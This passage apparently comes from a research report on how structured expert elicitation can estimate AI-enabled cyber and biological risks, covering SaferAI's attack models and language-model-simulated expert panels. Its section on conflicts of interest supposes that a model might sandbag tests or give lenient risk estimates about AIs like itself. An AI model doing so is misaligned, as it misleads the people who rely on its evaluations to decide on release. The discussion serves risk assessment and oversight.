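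Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least *ρ* in Calleo's model, the effective number can never exceed

3.7/*ρ*.

That is about 15 questions with a correlation of 0.25 and about seven with a correlation of 0.5. Questions about AI progress are especially likely to be related. For example, the four AI results that forecasters underestimated in the 2022 tournament were related.

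### Training, asking for the range first, and discussion

Nearly every guide recommends training experts to judge probabilities, but there is little evidence that training works. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of a few studies on undergraduates, but of no formal study that has proved training's value in structured protocols. The lecture in Slovic and colleagues' experiment helped only a little. Practice questions are still worth including because they show whether people have understood the task.

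Asking for a range before the best guess should reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment by Speirs-Bridge and others in which experts were less overconfident if they also chose their own level of confidence and the analyst then adjusted the range. That result supports using IDEA's four questions together more than it supports asking for the range first. For the probability of a one-off event, Hanea, Hemming and Nane call the benefit of asking for the range first a "sensible but insufficiently tested intuition".

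Discussion between rounds has better support. Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions about world events, working in groups of about ten. Most participants' forecasts became more accurate after the discussion. The most active participants in the discussions also tended to be the most accurate.

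The study had no control group that answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. Active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with. But Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found improvement in a separate study of natural resource management. Discussion probably helps, at least when people explain their reasons and then answer privately. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students saw only each other's numbers, and their average didn't improve.

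Participants in the tournament also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. Hanea, McBride and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges caused this, because those who talked more did not become noticeably more confident. Among participants who answered at least 20 questions, range width was not clearly related to accuracy. Decision-makers should therefore not assume that a panel has learned something just because its ranges have narrowed.

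None of this shows which protocol is best. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no experiment large enough to compare the protocols properly. O'Hagan explains that such an experiment would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and many questions in their field whose answers later became known.

### Seed questions for something that has never happened

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the question of interest. Hanea, Hemming and Nane therefore want the two kinds of question to have the same format and require the same kind of thinking. No seed question can fully meet that standard for an AI-assisted epidemic, because no such epidemic has happened.

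Other rare events are a poor substitute. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.3% chance of happening next year. If those probabilities are right, there is a 74% chance that none will happen. If the true probability of each is 1.5%, five times higher, that chance is still 22%. A year with none of these disasters would therefore be only weak evidence that the estimates were not five times too low. Writing 100 such questions would also be a lot of work.

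The more practical approach is to break the risk into inputs and write seed questions about those that researchers can observe.

| Seed question | Input it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates in a forthcoming uplift trial, with and without AI | How much a model helps novices | The stages of an attack that the trial omits |
| The next model's score on a biology test | How fast AI is improving | Whether a better score means more help in practice |
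| The number of people found pursuing biological agents next year | How many people try | Attempts that nobody detects |
| The size of next year's natural outbreaks | How far a disease spreads | Whether an engineered disease would spread differently |

The question about people pursuing biological agents has this difficulty, because the database that Righetti used records only about 0.4 such people a year. The answer would be zero in roughly two years out of three, and a zero would hardly distinguish an expert who expected 0.1 people a year from one who expected 0.5.

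Uplift trials are the best source of seed questions for weapons thresholds. They measure something close to what experts have to judge, and nobody knows the results in advance. The organizers could collect a panel's forecasts while the trial is running and score them when it ends. This would cost little compared with the trial. The main drawback is that questions from the same trial are closely related, because an expert who misjudges beginners will probably get most of them wrong. If such questions had a correlation of 0.5, Calleo's limit means that a single trial could be worth at most about seven independent questions, however many tasks and dates the organizers asked about. Several smaller trials with different tasks would test the experts better.

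The forecasts for Active Site's trial show how much such seed questions might change a risk estimate. Relying on the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results would have cut the panel's median estimate by roughly half. But those 15 still disagreed widely, presumably because they differed on attackers and accidents, which the trial didn't test.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls this a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve. It recommends asking a mixture of questions with different strengths. For AI thresholds, that could mean using seed questions about uplift, AI progress and disease, and weighting experts separately on each topic. A virologist who predicts laboratory results well would then get more weight when estimating novices' success rates, but not when estimating the number of terrorists.

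Equal weights are easier to defend for inputs that have no good seed questions, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack. A company could also calculate the total risk twice, once with performance weights where available and once with equal weights throughout. If the results fell on opposite sides of its limit, the decision would depend on how far success in predicting trials carries over to predicting attacks, and the company should say so when it publishes the decision.

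## What happened when these methods were applied to AI risk?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used structured elicitation to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its first study covered one step of one attack. Experts disagreed about what a test score means outside the test, and discussion didn't settle the disagreement. Its second study modeled nine attacks from start to finish. In that study, language models standing in for experts sometimes gave very different answers from people.

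### One step of one attack

In their 2025 pilot study, Murray and colleagues described a hypothetical criminal group attacking a large US company. The group has already got in with a deceptive email and now has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put its chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would raise that chance.

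The experts judged the AI's ability from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with the fastest human team's time on each. SaferAI picked five, with fastest times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one their AI could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

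Nine of the 20 people invited took part, in two groups. Two left after an hour, and SaferAI removed the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. That left seven people for the two easiest puzzles and five for the rest. The table shows each group's average before and after discussion, calculated from the individual answers.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
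|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% |

Discussion brought people closer to others in their own group. One person in Group B changed their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. On the four-hour puzzle, someone in Group A went from 40% to 55% after seeing that the other two had answered 55% and 60%. But the gap between the groups on that puzzle grew from 18 to 25 points.

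For the hardest puzzle, all three people in Group A ended at 70% or 75%, and both people in Group B ended at 38%. The average of all five was 58%, which was nobody's estimate. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have found close agreement on either 72% or 38%, and would not have known that another group could reach a very different answer.

Group A thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use an AI effectively. SaferAI concludes that uplift trials might resolve the disagreement but more puzzles wouldn't.

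The design probably affected the answers too. The experts saw the 25% figure before making their own estimates, which could have anchored them. They also saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said afterward that they felt a pull to raise their answer each time.

### Modeling nine complete attacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating the yearly damage from a whole attack.

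1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, SaferAI's categories gave about 560 combinations, which it cut to nine.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per successful attack.
3. Estimate each of these without AI, using statistics and incident reports.
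4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI could help with each one.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if an AI could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the experts' ranges many times over.

To test whether reviewers would simply accept the figures from the third step, SaferAI once falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert, along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person, and small errors would be harder to spot than large ones.

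*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who alter invoices to state hackers who steal weapons designs. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them, a ransomware attack in which criminals steal and encrypt a small or medium-sized business's data and demand payment.

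SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each person had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters.

That is too much work to do for all nine scenarios, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight. It asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

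### From a test score to yearly damage

To estimate the effect of the best AI of late 2025, SaferAI first had to convert test scores into a level of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench puzzles it was given. SaferAI counted another five puzzles as failures, which gave a score of 48% (about 20 of 42), and assumed that the model could solve the easiest 48% of the puzzles. The hardest of those had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes.

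The nine human experts had considered only five Cybench puzzles, the hardest of which had taken 11 minutes, so their version of the model greatly understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's capability. The simulated experts had considered ten puzzles, including one that had taken 43 minutes.

The conversion was rougher for the other test, BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. OpenAI's o3 found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, it treated o3 as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although o3 had found only two of those. SaferAI calls this procedure imperfect. A single scale of difficulty can't accurately describe an AI that fails easy tasks and solves hard ones.

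The simulation then looks up each expert's estimates for that level of ability. Here is a simplified version of the ransomware calculation, with fewer stages than the real model. The number of groups and the three success rates without AI come from SaferAI's study. The other inputs are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 26 |
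| Chance of getting in | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 75% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | $420 million | $1.08 billion |

No input rises by more than 30%, but the expected damage rises 2.6-fold.

The real simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats. Keeping each expert's answers together is a good choice because one person's errors tend to be correlated, and mixing answers from different people would hide that correlation.

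### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, but that result should be treated with caution because SaferAI had no suitable test of persuasion and inferred AI's help with phishing from hacking tests.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But SaferAI found another cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Suppose the estimates with and without AI both have a median of $100 million and are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation on that scale falls from 1 without AI to 0.5 with it, the expected damage falls from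 $165 million to $113 million. AI would appear to prevent almost a third of the damage only because the experts were more confident.

In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. But the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Because these quantities are multiplied together, estimates 70% lower for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage would make the total about 37 times lower. The actual gap in the estimated increase in risk was sometimes more than tenfold.

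This doesn't show that the people were right. One gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, which would be reasonable, but others hardly did. Still, if people would also have given higher estimates in the other eight scenarios, SaferAI's results for those are too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions yet, and the possible tenfold difference between panels is a sufficient reason to follow that advice.

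### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

The case for dividing a risk into steps is that people can answer narrow questions more easily. A cybersecurity specialist knows something about how often intruders gain administrator rights, but may have no idea how much damage AI will cause each year. Narrow steps also match narrow tests, and make it easier to see where experts disagree. In the ransomware workshop, some thought AI would bring in new criminal groups. Others pointed out that the main barrier isn't technical, since one ransomware organization had required a deposit of one bitcoin from anyone who wanted to join.

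Murray and colleagues also describe problems with dividing a question into smaller ones. An expert who estimates whether an attacker will get in can draw on experience of how such attempts usually end, but separate estimates for specific methods leave out any method that nobody listed. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer different questions, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen. SaferAI therefore tries not to divide a step when there are data on how the step usually turns out but not on how attackers carry it out.

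One objection raised in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post on LessWrong, was that the number of attacks might rise steeply once an attack becomes very profitable, and that companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defenses.

Suppose 100 groups each attempt one attack a year and 10% succeed, giving ten successful attacks. If AI doubles the success rate, a simple model predicts 20. If the profits then attract another 100 groups, there will be 40. If companies respond by improving their security until only 6% of the 200 attempts succeed, there will be 12. The simple model's estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

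SaferAI agreed that these effects exist but doubted that direct estimates handle them better. An expert who estimates the total has to work out all the reactions in their head. In SaferAI's experience, experts interpret even very narrow questions differently, and a broad question leaves more room for this. SaferAI's experts could also allow for new attackers when they estimated the number of groups, but the simulation doesn't connect that number to the success rate, and it leaves out improvements in defense.

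Neither side has an experiment comparing the two approaches on AI risk. A reasonable compromise is to use fewer, larger steps. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It identifies one main bottleneck, which is finding a flaw that lets a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything.

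Organizers can also ask experts for both direct and step-by-step estimates, as Righetti did with his reviewers. A large difference between an expert's two estimates would show that the expert had left something out of one of them. For now, the largest biological survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, uses direct estimates, while the cyber models use step-by-step ones.

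SaferAI compares its models to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and expects them to improve as people criticize particular numbers. That is a good reason to publish them. But the reactor study understated its uncertainty, which is a reason for caution in using the first version of SaferAI's models.

### Replacing the panel with language models

Human Delphi studies often take three or four months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces all the participants with language models, which play five specialists and the facilitator. Fritz also coauthored SaferAI's study of the nine attacks.

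Nobody can check such a panel's estimates of attack risk, so Lorenz and Fritz tested it on three cybersecurity benchmarks whose scores were known. They hid one AI system's score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores. Estimates from the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and average errors of about 5 to 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

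These are good results, but the task is much easier than estimating a risk. The panel could see how similar systems had scored and mostly had to place the missing one among them. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The panel's success depended heavily on knowing which AI systems are better than others, which is much less useful for estimating how many criminals will attempt an attack.

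On one benchmark, the panel made its largest error when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel could see. A company assessing a new frontier model is usually in the same position as the panel was then. The panel's stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

A high correlation alone can't rule out bias. If the true risks of three attacks are 1%, 2% and 3%, a panel that answers 10%, 20% and 30% has a correlation of 1 with the true risks, even though every estimate is ten times too high. The small average errors on the benchmarks rule out this kind of bias there, but nobody can calculate the error for an attack that has never happened.

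Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. On the questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by about 17. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher answers than Group A, but SaferAI's simulated experts had been closer to the more skeptical people. A company that replaced its experts with a language model could therefore favor one group's view without realizing it.

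In a study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human median of 120. The two models' medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. In general, the models agreed with people on estimates near known values and diverged on those further away, where a decision-maker most needs help.

Simulated panels do have an advantage in that researchers can quickly reword a question and ask it again. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated specialists gave surprisingly low estimates of ransom payments. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The specialists' written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the two to get $165,000, but the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording and reran the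 question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding and fixing the same misunderstanding in a human panel might take weeks.

### Borrowed errors and conflicts of interest

Language models learn from the papers and threat reports that experts write and read, so they may well repeat the experts' mistakes. If the published reports exaggerate attackers' skill, a human panel and a simulated one will both overestimate it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Lorenz and Fritz found that human and simulated panels gave similar kinds of reasons at broadly comparable rates, which could reflect good reasoning by both or a shared source of error.

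Researchers could test whether a language model shares the experts' error by asking it to forecast results that surprised them, such as those of Active Site's laboratory trial. The model would need to have been trained before the results came out, so that it didn't already know them. If it overestimated the novices' success as much as the human forecasters did, it would probably share their error.

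Using one model to simulate several specialists doesn't help much. After they saw a summary of each other's answers, specialists played by the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.4 points. If the errors of five simulated specialists have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their answers is about as informative as averaging those of 1.1 independent experts. Using models from several developers would be better, although those models were trained on much of the same text.

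A language model may also have to assess models like itself. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its simulated experts, and that model's Cybench score also helped define the best AI of the time, so it was estimating the danger of an AI with abilities like its own. The simulated experts gave lower risk estimates than people did, as they would if the model were lenient toward similar AIs. But the questions described a hypothetical AI by the tasks it could solve, with no obvious sign that the model was judging itself. Another Claude model gave higher risk estimates than GPT-5.1 in Lorenz and Fritz's tests, so Claude models don't seem to be lenient in general.

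The conflict would be more serious if a company used its newest model to decide whether that model was safe to release. A model that held back on tests to seem less capable could also give low estimates of the risk its abilities pose. The company could reduce this danger by getting the estimates from other developers' models and comparing those estimates with a human panel's.

### Why biology is harder

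Cyberattacks are common, so an estimate of the risk without AI can start from police statistics, insurance costs and incident reports. These data have large gaps because victims often don't report attacks and attackers rarely publicize their failures, which makes success rates hard to estimate. Criminals also change their methods quickly. Despite these problems, people would notice if the number of ransomware attacks doubled.

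SaferAI has made one prediction that people can check this way. One of its models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Changes in law enforcement or defenses could also affect that number, so the result would not be conclusive, but it would be more feedback than most estimates of AI risk get.

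For biological weapons, the best available evidence is mostly the absence of attacks, which Murray and colleagues note can set an upper limit on the risk. Thirty years without an attack that kills 100,000 people rules out only a constant yearly risk above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 0.3%, the median expert estimate for all human-caused epidemics of that size, would take about 1,000 years without an attack, which is too long to check estimates made for the AI of 2026.

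Fewer people know both biology and AI than know both cybersecurity and AI, so good expert panels on biological risk are harder to assemble. Biological risk is also harder to test, because researchers can let an AI attack a copy of a real computer network but can't let anyone practice with a real biological weapon.

Cybersecurity's advantage is smaller for the worst attacks. Two of SaferAI's scenarios involve state hackers cutting off electricity, in one case to about a million customers, and there are few precedents for that. Experts in both fields also have to judge how a test score translates into help for an attacker, because incident data can't show it.

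### Do companies use these methods?

The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), already advises companies to divide an attack into a sequence of steps and to update their threat models regularly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of each event depends on other events. SaferAI also uses these networks. But a company can follow all this advice without checking whether the people who supply its probabilities are good at estimating them.

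It is unclear whether any company has used a scored, structured protocol to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's decision on Astra, relied mainly on tests, an uplift trial, expert red-teaming, staff surveys and the judgment of senior staff. These five decisions at two companies don't show what Google DeepMind or other developers do, and a company might use a scored panel without describing it publicly.

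SaferAI's human experts needed up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, and a company may have only days between its final tests and a release. But experts can do this work before the model exists, because SaferAI asks them what would follow if an AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty. When the company has a new model, it only has to look up that model's score. The experts would thus commit to their estimates before they or their employer knew which answer would delay a product.
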